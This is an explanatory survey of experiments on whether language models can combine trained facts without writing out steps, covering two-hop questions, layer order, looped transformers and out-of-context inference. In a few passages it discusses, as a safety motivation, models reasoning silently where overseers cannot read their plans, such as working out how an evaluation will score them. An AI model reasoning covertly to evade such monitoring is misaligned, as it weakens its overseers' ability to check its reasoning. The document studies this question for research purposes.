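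The comparison is limited, because a person's lapses are occasional. The models in the degree experiment kept failing until they wrote the facts down, even though they had practised the question extensively. Models that accept both the old and the new answer to the same question are even harder to describe as believing either.

It is reasonable to call a fact "stored" if it guides the model's answers whenever the model has written it down, but misleading if the fact appears only as the end of a memorized sentence. Experimenters can avoid disputes over the word by reporting which tests a fact passes and whether the model was allowed to write out its reasoning.

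## Combining two trained facts without writing the steps down

The models in the degree experiment could use a trained fact once they had written it down. A two-hop question requires more, because the model has to recall one fact and then use it to find another. An example about invented people is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Hay is the bridge entity, the person who links the two facts.

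### Three routes to the same answer

When the prompt contains both facts, one attention layer can carry "Hay" from the sentence about the marriage to the position where the model answers. A later layer can use that name to find the sentence about Hay's birth and copy "Showing". The model doesn't need to retrieve either fact from its weights, and "Hay" appears as an input token in both sentences.

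A model still has to take the two steps in the right order, which some models can't do reliably. Part 4.2 of Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* tested this with seven short sentences. Three gave a birth year, three linked people born in the same year, and the last was a question that required following one link and then finding the year. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first.

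Suppose both facts are in the weights and the model may write out its steps. It starts with "Russ's spouse is Hay", which requires recalling only one fact. In the next forward pass, the model processes "Hay" from the bottom layer up, like any word in the prompt, so it again has to recall only one fact to continue "Hay was born in". Chain of thought turns the marriage from a trained fact into a prompted one and splits the two-hop question into two easier ones. If the model recalls each fact 95% of the time, independently of the other, it should name the right city about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95).

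Writing the steps down can't put a fact into the context if the model fails to recall it. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four-step questions about real people and places. Chain of thought raised accuracy on the whole question by 21.9 percentage points when models could answer all four steps separately, but lowered it by 0.7 points when they got three of the steps wrong.

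On the third route, the facts are in the weights and the model must give the city immediately. It has to get from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing within its forward passes, without writing "Hay".

### The experiment with invented couples

Russ and Hay come from *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), the first version of a paper that Balesni, Korbak and Evans later renamed *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. AI safety was part of the reason they studied whether models can combine facts silently. If a model can't, it has to write its plans down, where people can read them.

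The researchers invented 693 triplets, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. They wrote four question-and-answer pairs for each triplet. Two pairs each asked about a single fact, and the other two asked the same two-hop question, one with an immediate answer and one with the steps written out. The researchers wrote each pair in 30 wordings.

For 450 triplets, the training data included all four pairs, so the models could practise answering two-hop questions immediately. For the other 243, it included only the two single facts. The total was

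(450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data, then asked them the two-hop questions about the 243 couples. All four models answered questions about the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, and Llama's accuracy was 0%.

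A model that never gives the right city might still assign it a higher probability than wrong ones. To check, the researchers compared Llama's and Qwen's loss on the correct answers with their loss after shuffling the answers among the questions. The two losses were nearly the same throughout training, so the city "Showing" was about as likely an answer for Russ's spouse as for anyone else's.

Practice on the 450 couples didn't help Llama answer immediately either. It stayed at chance whether or not its training data included two-hop questions. Removing the written-out answers from the data did make Llama worse at two-hop questions with chain of thought, so practice helped with that skill.

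The test of single facts reused questions from the training data, so a model that had only memorized sentences could have passed it. But memorized sentences alone wouldn't have let the models combine the facts by writing out the steps, so the facts must have been reasonably accessible.

### Facts in one document, and a fact from pretraining

Questions about the same couples became easier when the two facts appeared together. In one test, Balesni and colleagues used training documents that each stated a couple's marriage and then the spouse's birthplace. In another, without fine-tuning, they put the facts in Llama's prompt, mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples.

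They also fine-tuned Llama on facts that linked invented people to real things. For example, one fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, so the researchers could ask it who created Nadia's favourite language. They built 17 small datasets like this, each with about 20 invented facts.

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy of immediate answers (Llama 3 8B) |
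|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning documents | 0% |
| The same fine-tuning document | Above zero |
| The prompt | Above zero |
| One from fine-tuning, the other from pretraining | About 20% |

When both facts appear in the same document, the model may learn the answer as one association instead of combining two facts. If the city "Showing" follows "Russ" and "Hay" in a document, training teaches the model to predict the city directly from Russ's name. Adding details about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered the accuracy, and adding facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the loss remained better than chance.

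The Scala result is better evidence of composition, because no document could have linked Nadia to Odersky before the researchers invented her. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones, so even perfect composition would have given roughly 65% accuracy. The actual accuracy was 20%, about a third of that, and it varied greatly between categories. Some names might have helped the model guess. For example, Virtanen is a Finnish surname, and one invented fact was that Nadia was born in Finland. But a surname gives no clue to a programming language.

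It is unclear why the mixture works when two invented facts fail. The researchers ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases as explanations.

### Whether the facts are in the right layers

The layer-order account attributes models' failures to the order in which their layers run. A forward pass goes through the layers once, from bottom to top. If the weights that link Russ to Hay are in layer 20 and those that link Hay to Hay's birthplace, Showing, are in layer 10, the model has already passed layer 10 by the time it retrieves Hay, so it can't look up where Hay was born.

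A toy version shows the problem exactly. Let r, h and s be vectors for Russ, Hay and Showing, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. One layer stores the marriage as W₁ = hrᵀ, and another stores the birthplace as W₂ = shᵀ. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so it multiplies that vector by I + W, where I leaves the vector unchanged. With the marriage in the lower layer, the result for Russ is

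(I + W₂)(I + W₁)r = (I + W₂)(r + h) = r + h + s.

The city is in the final vector. With the layers swapped, the result is

(I + W₁)(I + W₂)r = (I + W₁)r = r + h.

The birthplace layer receives only r, which doesn't match its key, so it adds nothing. Hay appears only after that layer has run.

But this account alone can't easily explain a score of zero. If training put each fact at a random depth, the marriage would be lower than the birthplace for about half the couples, by symmetry. The model should then get about 50% of the questions right. Requiring a gap between the two lookups lowers this figure, but not by enough. If the gap has to be at least a fraction g of the network's depth, the chance that a couple's facts are far enough apart and in the right order is

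(1 − g)²/2.

If the gap is a quarter of the network, that is still 28%. It falls below 1% only if the gap exceeds about 86% of the network.

But facts may not be spread at random, and if a model stores them all in the same few middle layers, hardly any pair will be in a usable order. Balesni and colleagues tested this by controlling where Llama stored the facts. They trained it on the marriages while changing only layers 0 to 12, and then on the birthplaces while changing only layers 12 to 24. The loss on immediate answers improved slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at single facts and at two-hop questions with chain of thought.

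This result counts against the simplest form of the account, but the experiment may not have completely forced the order. Changing only the lower layers ensures that the new information enters there, but the layers above may still have to turn it into "Hay", in which case the lookup would finish later than the researchers intended.

They also tried to make the model identify Hay partway through the forward pass. The training loss became

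loss = (next-token loss) + c × (bridge loss),

where the bridge loss was low if an intermediate vector represented Hay. In one version, the researchers translated that vector into token probabilities and rewarded a high probability for "Hay". In the other, they rewarded similarity between the vector and the model's input vector for "Hay". The constant c was 0.01 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

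Neither version improved immediate answers. The bridge loss reached zero for the couples in training, but for new couples the intermediate vectors hardly represented the spouse. In the version with token probabilities, the loss on new couples was around 10, or a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000 for the right name. The models had apparently memorized which spouse to represent for each training question. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a model that found Hay in time would then find Showing.

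### One name in two forms

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model represents a name differently when it is about to produce the name than when it reads it. Wang and Sun proposed a similar mismatch for reversals. To answer immediately, the model has to look up Hay's birthplace from the first representation, although it learned the birthplace from the second.

The toy model can include this by letting the marriage layer produce h′ instead of h. The birthplace layer then returns

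W₂h′ = s(h · h′).

The model retrieves the city at full strength if the two forms are identical (a dot product of 1), but not at all if they are at right angles (a dot product of 0), even with the layers in the right order.

In *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial facts for a very long time. They found that the models could learn to combine the facts through grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones. The models still couldn't combine facts that they had never practised combining.

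Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* to find out why. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop examples, which covered 38,000 of those facts. The other 2,000 appeared only as single facts.

The model soon memorized the two-hop examples, and after much more training it perfectly answered new two-hop questions about the practised facts. Later it improved on questions that started from an unpractised fact and ended with a practised one. Questions that ended with an unpractised fact stayed near chance, however long the training lasted. In the example of the couples, the model had to have practised using Hay's birthplace as the final step of a two-hop question, but whether it had practised using Russ's marriage in one mattered little.

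Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by what the upper layers learn. When the model completes the single fact "Hay was born in", the lower layers find the birthplace, Showing, and the upper layers only convert its vector into the output token. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers have to look up the birthplace. They don't learn to do this from training on the single fact, and can do it only for facts that were used as a final step in training. On this account, the model needs to store the birthplace twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones.

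Several interventions support this explanation. In one, the researchers replaced the intermediate vector for the bridge entity with one from a different fact about the same entity. As training went on, the model kept its correct answer more often after this swap, just as its accuracy on new questions rose, so it had come to represent the entity the same way in different contexts. In another test, they continued training only the upper layers, using internal vectors to represent the unpractised facts. The model became much better at the questions it had been failing, even though this training included no two-hop examples.

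They then built a version in which the top four layers were copies of the bottom four, so the model in effect ran the same layers twice. A fact the model looked up on the first pass was therefore also available on the second, wherever it was stored. This version reached 97% accuracy on questions that ended with an unpractised fact and 84% when both facts were unpractised. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the scores were 79% and 66%.

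Looping also made the two forms of an entity more alike. In the ordinary model, the bridge entity's vector in the middle of a two-hop question had a cosine similarity of −0.003 to the vector the model formed in its early layers when it read the entity's name. With looped layers, the similarity was 0.81. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product h · h′ in the toy model, so the ordinary model roughly matches the case above in which almost nothing comes back, and the looped model roughly matches the case in which most of it does.

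Extra internal computation seems to help larger models too. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a method that gives a model additional reasoning steps without a written chain of thought. It reports accuracy close to that of chain of thought on two-hop questions, including questions about facts learned in fine-tuning.

### How far practice carries over

Zhang and colleagues trained their model on artificial symbols. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of failure in English text. They gave each person in Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies a friend and an enemy, so that they could ask a model questions such as when someone's closest friend was born.

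They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies and added various kinds of two-hop text about some of the people. The rest, the held-out group, appeared only in single facts. After fine-tuning on questions about part of the exposed group, the smallest GPT-2 gave these percentages of correct immediate answers to two-hop questions:

| Extra text about the exposed group in pretraining | Other exposed people | Held-out people |
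|---|---|---|
| Single facts, repeated as database entries | 1% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences that name the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences that leave it out | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and database entries | 76% | 1% |

The model in the top row answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, so it had learned nearly all the individual facts. Text that named the bridge entity didn't help on its own, though a person might find it the clearest explanation. Karmim and colleagues suggest that text without the bridge entity is closer to what the test requires. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% under every condition, and larger models, with up to 774 million weights, did no better on the held-out group.

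The 76% may overstate how much the model learned to reason. Pretraining had already included combined facts about the exposed people, so the model could have learned associations specific to them. The researchers conclude this too, because a general method of combining facts should also have worked for the held-out group.

They conclude that a model can combine facts without writing the steps down only for people who appeared in two-hop text during pretraining. That seems too strong, since Llama scored about 20% on questions about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who appeared in no pretraining text. The narrower pattern that Zhang and colleagues found fits all three experiments better. The invented birthplaces in the couples experiment had never served as the last step of a two-hop question in training, and neither had the facts about held-out friends. The identity of Scala's creator probably had,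 somewhere in Llama's pretraining data. Nobody has checked that data, so this reading of the results is plausible but not established.

Some relations don't need two lookups. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) trained models on statements such as a < b and b < c, then asked about a < c without repeating the statements. Training changed only the input vectors of the new symbols. The models mostly did better than chance, but they weren't consistent from one question to the next.

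Shaki and colleagues found that the new vectors had an orderly structure, which suggests that most of the reasoning happened during training. For example, training could place a, b and c at 1, 2 and 3 along some direction. The model could then compare a with c without going through b. Marriages and birthplaces have no such order, because nothing about Russ makes one city more likely than another until the model has identified Hay.

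### Questions about real people and things

Researchers were asking models two-hop questions about real facts before the experiments with invented ones. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model fails a two-hop question even though it can answer both single-fact questions. The rate was high and remained so in models with up to 175 billion weights.

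*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) found that whether models combined two facts internally depended heavily on the subject of the question. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) examined models' internal processing and found that in many cases the model had identified the bridge entity, but its later layers didn't use it. This fits both the layer-order account and the idea that the entity is in the wrong form.

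Balesni and colleagues tested commercial and open models on Biran and colleagues' questions, such as who founded the record label of The Centurians. They counted only questions for which the model knew both single facts. Every model, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did considerably better with chain of thought. Without chain of thought, Llama 3.1 405B scored 0% on about half of the question categories and did reasonably well on a few. If the model had a general ability to combine facts, its scores should have varied less between categories.

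More recent models do better on harder questions. Gu and colleagues wrote 967 four-step questions, each with at least one mathematical step, and gave four options for the final answer, so guessing would get 25% right.

| Model | Asked for the answer directly | Asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% |
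| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% |

Even when models could answer all four steps separately, they got only about 60% of the full questions right if they weren't asked to reason. With chain of thought, they got about 82% right. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain the whole difference between the columns.

The direct scores are an unreliable measure of silent reasoning because a model asked for a direct answer may still write something before it chooses, and because the options can reveal some of the steps. One question asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to choose 3 people from 7. The author is Bernard Shaw, who was from Ireland, and N is 35, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933. The other options are the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, so a model can tell from the list that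 the country is Ireland without knowing who wrote *Candida*.

Exact matches were much rarer when the models had to write the answer without options to choose from. GPT-5.4 scored 22.9% when asked directly and 27.1% with chain of thought. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded slightly differently, so the true scores may be higher.

The older results may underestimate what current models can do. In his 2026 primer, Evans, who co-authored the couples experiment, recommends starting with recent blog posts by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He calls them "a notable update on past work" on multi-hop reasoning.

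A model is also more likely to miss a fact when a question needs several. Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning cut the strongest models' recall failures from about 30% of facts to 11–12%. If a model recalls 70% of single facts directly, and its failures are independent, it will recall both facts for only 49% of two-hop questions. If it recalls 88% of single facts, it will recall both for 77%. Part of the benefit of chain of thought on real two-hop questions could therefore come from better recall of each fact. Tests that leave out questions whose single facts the model doesn't know, such as the one by Balesni and colleagues, largely avoid this problem.

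### Correct answers that need only one step

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining the two facts. For example, one test question in a 2025 paper is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, because she was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But a model could give that answer without knowing the year, either because it associates Johansson with the United States or because the United States has hosted more Summer Games than any other country.

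Biran and colleagues tried to remove questions that a model can answer without combining two facts. They deleted part of each question and checked whether the model could still answer. For example, if a model can name the founder of The Centurians' record label when the question leaves out the band's name, it is guessing, and they exclude the question. This test misses answers that the model learned directly from a web page linking the band to the founder.

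To deal with that, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Their paper, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, is the one with the Olympics question. The filter makes a correct answer more convincing, but it mostly leaves questions about more obscure combinations, because well-known people appear alongside almost everything connected with them. A model may be able to combine facts about famous people too, but the test wouldn't show it.

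Shortcuts and real composition can also occur together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered two-hop questions and found a two-step process alongside a direct association between the question and the answer. Such a model may therefore be both reasoning and remembering when it answers.

### Failures that the experiment may have caused

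Invented facts rule out memorized answers, but they can make a model seem less capable than it is. In the first version of their paper, for example, Balesni and colleagues called the result of the couples experiment a complete failure and suggested that it might reflect a fundamental limitation of language models. After the experiment with Scala, they concluded that models can combine separately learned facts if one of them comes from pretraining.

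The invented person Hay appears in only two facts, once as a spouse and once as someone with a birthplace. A real entity such as Scala appears in many thousands of sentences, in every grammatical position, which may lead the model to learn one representation that works as both input and output. Results from the looped model suggest that a shared representation would help, but no one has shown that pretraining produces one for Scala.

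The experiments also differed greatly in how much two-hop practice they gave. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that grokking depends on the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts. Zhang and colleagues' training data had 7.2 two-hop examples for every practised single fact, whereas each practised couple had one two-hop fact for two single facts. The couples experiment may have had too few two-hop examples per single fact for the models to learn a general method. Ordinary pretraining text might not have a high enough ratio either.

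Models fail at reversals whether they learned the facts in fine-tuning or pretraining, which is some evidence that fine-tuned facts aren't so unusual. But two-hop questions could differ from reversals in this respect, and the gap between 0% for two invented facts and 20% for one suggests that they do.

Two-hop trivia questions may also be a poor guide to the silent reasoning that worries safety researchers, such as a model working out how an evaluation will score it. Balesni and colleagues note that the relevant facts for such reasoning might be in the model's context, or much more prominent in its weights than the birthplace of somebody's spouse.

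## How a trained fact spreads to conclusions that no document states

Llama scored 20% on questions such as who created Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language, which suggests that a model can combine a new fact with an old one. The same could happen whenever a model learns something new about a person. If it learns that a man has moved to Tokyo, its answers about the language his neighbours speak should change too, even though no document mentions him and Japanese together.

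### One new fact and one old one

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied this case in OLMo-7b, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", which matched 20 invented people with 20 cities, then gave it the prompt "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". They ranked the possible languages by the probability the model gave each one and recorded the position of the correct one, counting from 0. Random guessing among 20 languages would give an average position of 9.5. After fine-tuning, the average was 0.00, so the correct language almost always came first.

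In a second set of facts, the new link came at the end of the chain. OLMo learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple. The right name had an average position of 1.80, which is far better than chance, although a name can be near the top without being the model's answer. This result is surprising because the transformer in Zhang and colleagues' experiments couldn't use a fact as the last step unless it had practised doing so, and OLMo had no such practice with these mayors.

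Feng and colleagues explain the results by what they call extractive structures. They sort the parts of the model that matter for a conclusion into three groups:

- Upstream parts process the question and produce a vector that represents John Doe.
- Informative parts, whose weights changed in fine-tuning, turn that vector into Tokyo.
- Downstream parts turn Tokyo into Japanese.

Only the informative parts have to change in fine-tuning, because the model learned the other two in pretraining. To find the informative parts, the researchers ask what would happen if a single part of the original model had its fine-tuned weights:

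informative score = log P(Japanese) with that part fine-tuned − log P(Japanese) with nothing fine-tuned.

They used an approximation of this score that is much quicker to compute for every part. For the languages, the scores were highest in the feed-forward networks of the early and middle layers, at the words "John Doe". For the mayors, the scores were highest in the late layers, at the last word of the prompt.

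To check this, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with some of the 32 layers frozen at their original weights. The table shows the average position of the right answer.

| Layers held at their original weights | Language of the person's city | Mayor of the landmark's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In every row but the last, the model recalled the trained facts perfectly. A test of recall would therefore miss the difference between the two middle rows, where the model got most of the languages wrong when one set of layers was held fixed and most of the mayors wrong when the other was. A fact can be floating for one inference and usable for another, depending on which layers store it. Since a training sentence doesn't show which inferences will later need the fact, Feng and colleagues recommend that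 anyone editing a fact in a model's weights do so throughout the layers.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* copies selected fine-tuned weights into the original model and finds a similar division between two pathways for retrieving a new fact, one at the words that name the entity and one at the last word before the answer. Either pathway is enough for some facts, but others need both.

This account doesn't explain why two new facts fail to combine. If fine-tuning stores each fact in both the early and late layers, Russ's marriage should be available in the early layers and Hay's birthplace in the late ones. Feng and colleagues always relied on pretraining for one of the two facts, so their experiments don't address the problem.

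#### How pretraining could teach the other half

Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to draw a conclusion when it reads that conclusion after learning the underlying fact. Suppose a model has learned that a writer lives in Tokyo, and it later reads that she speaks Japanese. It could memorize the second fact separately, or it could learn to predict "Japanese" from the city already stored in its weights. That link from city to language would then work for other people too.

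If this is right, the order of the training documents should matter. The researchers made up a rule that gave each city an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, then on only the "dax" sentences for 20 new people in the same cities. Every version of the model saw the same documents eight times each and learned them. But the model was much worse at inferring the new people's animals when all the "wug" sentences had come before the "dax" sentences. It still did somewhat better than chance, which Feng and colleagues attribute to another, unidentified mechanism.

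They also tried to move the rule from one model to another by arithmetic on the weights. One copy of the model learned the cities of the 80 people and then their animals. Another copy learned different cities for the same people and no animals. The grafted model had

weights = W(new cities) + [W(old cities, then animals) − W(old cities)].

The part in brackets is what the first copy gained when it learned the animals. If it learned a rule from cities to animals, the grafted model should give each person the animal of their new city. The average position of that animal improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, where the difference came from a model trained on the animals alone, the average position was 8.38. The animals of the old cities also moved up, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the model had partly memorized which animal went with which person.

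The results depend heavily on the training settings. At a learning rate about three times as high, OLMo seemed to learn the facts just as well but was considerably worse at inferring their implications. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 showed the same effects, but more weakly.

### True and false conclusions from the same process

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same process that leads models to correct conclusions also leads them to learn rules that are true only in their training data, such as one linking a city to an animal. They gave invented people one of five attributes, such as a city, and paired each attribute with a second, such as a language. The training data included the first attribute for everyone but the second for only 20% of people, and the models were tested on inferring the second for the rest.

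Only one of the five pairings, Paris with French, was true. The others included cities paired with the wrong languages and countries paired with programming languages. Each score is the average position of the expected answer among ten candidates, again counting from 0.

| Model | City and its language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
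|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Random guessing among the ten candidates would score 4.5. Five of the candidates are the wrong kind of answer, such as a city when the question asks for a language, so a model that had learned only which kind of answer to give would score 2. Of the 20 scores for made-up pairings, 17 are below 2, and ten of those are below 1. So models extend arbitrary associations to new people, sometimes after seeing only four examples of each pairing, though less reliably than true ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the true pairing was easier because it agreed with what the models had learned in pretraining.

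"Hallucination" may be too harsh a word for the false conclusions. If every French person whose programming language was given in the data used Java, a person might guess Java for the next French programmer too. The model either lacks a reason to doubt the pattern, such as the knowledge that countries don't determine programming languages, or fails to use it.

#### Why one layer is enough

Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward network. With attention fixed, its score for an answer a, given a person s and a relation r, is

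score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r).

The second term can favour languages over cities when the relation is "speaks", but it is the same for everybody. To choose French for Raul, the model therefore needs a suitable entry for Raul himself. Suppose training stated that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. A simplified piece of the matrix is

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
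| **Paris** | 1 | 1 |
| **French** | 1 | ? |

No training document states Raul's language, so the missing entry depends on which solution gradient descent reaches. If the model stores W as a single matrix, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The norm is 1.73 if the missing entry is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so the entry stays at 0 and the model learns nothing about Raul's language.

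Real transformers store W as the product of an output matrix and a value matrix. With W stored this way, gradient descent tends towards a small nuclear norm, as in Ma and colleagues' work on reversals. Changing the 0 to a 1 lowers that norm here too, so gradient descent tends to find the solution that assigns French to Raul. Storing W as a single matrix allows the same functions, so the two versions differ only in which function training finds.

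In the full proof, the margin between the right answer and any wrong one, for people whose second attribute never appeared, is at least

min(√(people shown with both attributes / people shown with one), 1).

Training requires a margin of at least 1 for the examples it includes. Suppose 4 people in a group of 20 appear in training with both attributes. If W is made up of two matrices, the other 16 people get a margin of at least √(4/16), or 0.5, for the missing attribute. If W is a single matrix, their margin between the possible languages is zero. In an experiment with 80 people, both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the one with two matrices could infer the missing attributes.

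The main argument for a single mechanism is that replacing "French" with "Java" in the small table wouldn't change any of the numbers. The model also never uses a link from Paris to French. It gives Raul what Alice has because they have something else in common, so one layer can do what looks like a two-step inference.

The proof covers a very simple model with no pretraining, so it doesn't show how much large models depend on this shortcut. Huang and colleagues advise caution about theories that merge the two matrices, as Zhu, Huang and colleagues did in their work on reversals. The reversal finding itself isn't in doubt, because results from a 24-layer model also supported it.

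### Working out a city from scattered distances

In the examples so far, the training data states the new fact outright. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a fact that its training documents only imply. They wanted to know whether removing dangerous information from training data would keep a model from learning it if clues remained.

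In their best-known task, a code such as "City 50337" stood for Paris. Each document gave the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 km away. The distances had random errors of up to 200 km. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 of these documents, covering five coded cities, and then asked it questions unrelated to distance. They did not allow chain of thought in any of the five tasks.

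| What each training document gave | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A distance or direction from a coded city | The city | Named it 56% of the time |
| One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin was | Often got the direction of the bias, but couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones |
| One input and output of a named function | The function | Defined most of the simple functions |
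| Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Both functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s was odd | Each hidden value | Gave the right value 80% probability on average |

Besides naming the city, the model could infer other facts about it. When asked to pick a common food in City 50337 from five options, a mix of French dishes and dishes from nearby countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

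The coins test most clearly whether a model can combine many documents. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80%. All the models preferred to answer 80%, but those trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly. Treutlein and colleagues could use the strength of that preference alone to tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

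Models could also invert the functions, even though they had only seen the input before the output. The researchers think the reversal curse doesn't apply here because models already know how to invert simple functions. Once a model has learned that a function adds 14, it can subtract 14, but it learned nothing in pretraining that would get it from a film to Daphne Barrington.

The failures suggest that the answer has to be familiar. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 chose Istanbul, even though its training data included distances from nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only famous cities. The model also struggled with more complicated functions, and it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to compose two functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

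#### The same documents in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also put the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions. The prompted model did worse than the fine-tuned one on every task. It essentially failed on the cities, coins and hidden values, and on the functions it beat the baseline by less than the fine-tuned model did. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at naming cities from the prompt, but prompting still didn't work as well as fine-tuning.

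The prompt held at most 200 documents, while training used about 5,000 for each city. But a lack of evidence is unlikely to be the main reason. Distances from three known places are enough to fix a point on a map, so 200 documents should leave little doubt about Paris even with the errors. Accuracy also barely changed between 10 documents and 200.

A more likely reason is the difference in available computation. With the documents in its prompt, the model had to work out the location without writing anything down, whereas fine-tuning could approach it gradually, over nearly 800 updates to the weights. Chain of thought might let a model work out the city from its prompt, but Treutlein and colleagues didn't test that. They also chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning can do and made no special effort to improve the prompts. The result therefore shows that training can beat prompting when the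 model can't write out its reasoning in either case, but it provides little evidence about a current model that can write out the geometry.

The model can't infer the city when the documents are in its prompt, so it is unlikely to do so by silently recalling them when someone asks about food. Treutlein and colleagues therefore conclude that it probably identified the city during training.

### One added vector

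In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for what had changed inside the model. They repeated the tasks with cities and functions on Gemma 3 12B and added one in which a model learns to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, and must then describe its own attitude to risk.

They fine-tuned a single layer with LoRA and measured what the added weights contributed at 40 different tokens. Half of the tokens came from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, which had nothing to do with the tasks. The contributions almost always lay along the same line, so the layer was in effect computing

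new vector = old vector + c × v,

where v is a fixed direction and only the amount c varies. The researchers then did without LoRA and trained a single vector from scratch. For cities and functions, they added it only where the code name appeared. On these tasks and on the risk task, the vector worked as well as LoRA or better.

The researchers hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, or of caution, and uses it in many kinds of answer. They propose that fine-tuning finds a vector that moves the model towards that representation. When they translated the vector from a model trained to avoid risk into words, the top ten included "cautious" and "lowering".

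This would explain how scattered distances lead to a fact about food. Training looks for the v that minimizes

Σ loss(distance i, given the code name's vector + v).

Training on each document moves v slightly towards values that make the distance it states more likely. A vector that leads the model to treat City 50337 as Paris makes all the stated distances more likely, because the model can already estimate distances from Paris. A question about food in City 50337 then becomes much like a question about food in Paris. In Feng and colleagues' terms, v acts as the informative part, and the model's existing knowledge of French food is downstream.

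If so, the model doesn't infer the city from the distances when it answers. The inference happened during training, as gradient descent added up many small corrections, and the forward pass only uses the result. Whether that counts as reasoning depends on whether the word covers training as well as the trained model. Either way, no chain of thought could reveal the inference, because it didn't take place while the model was writing.

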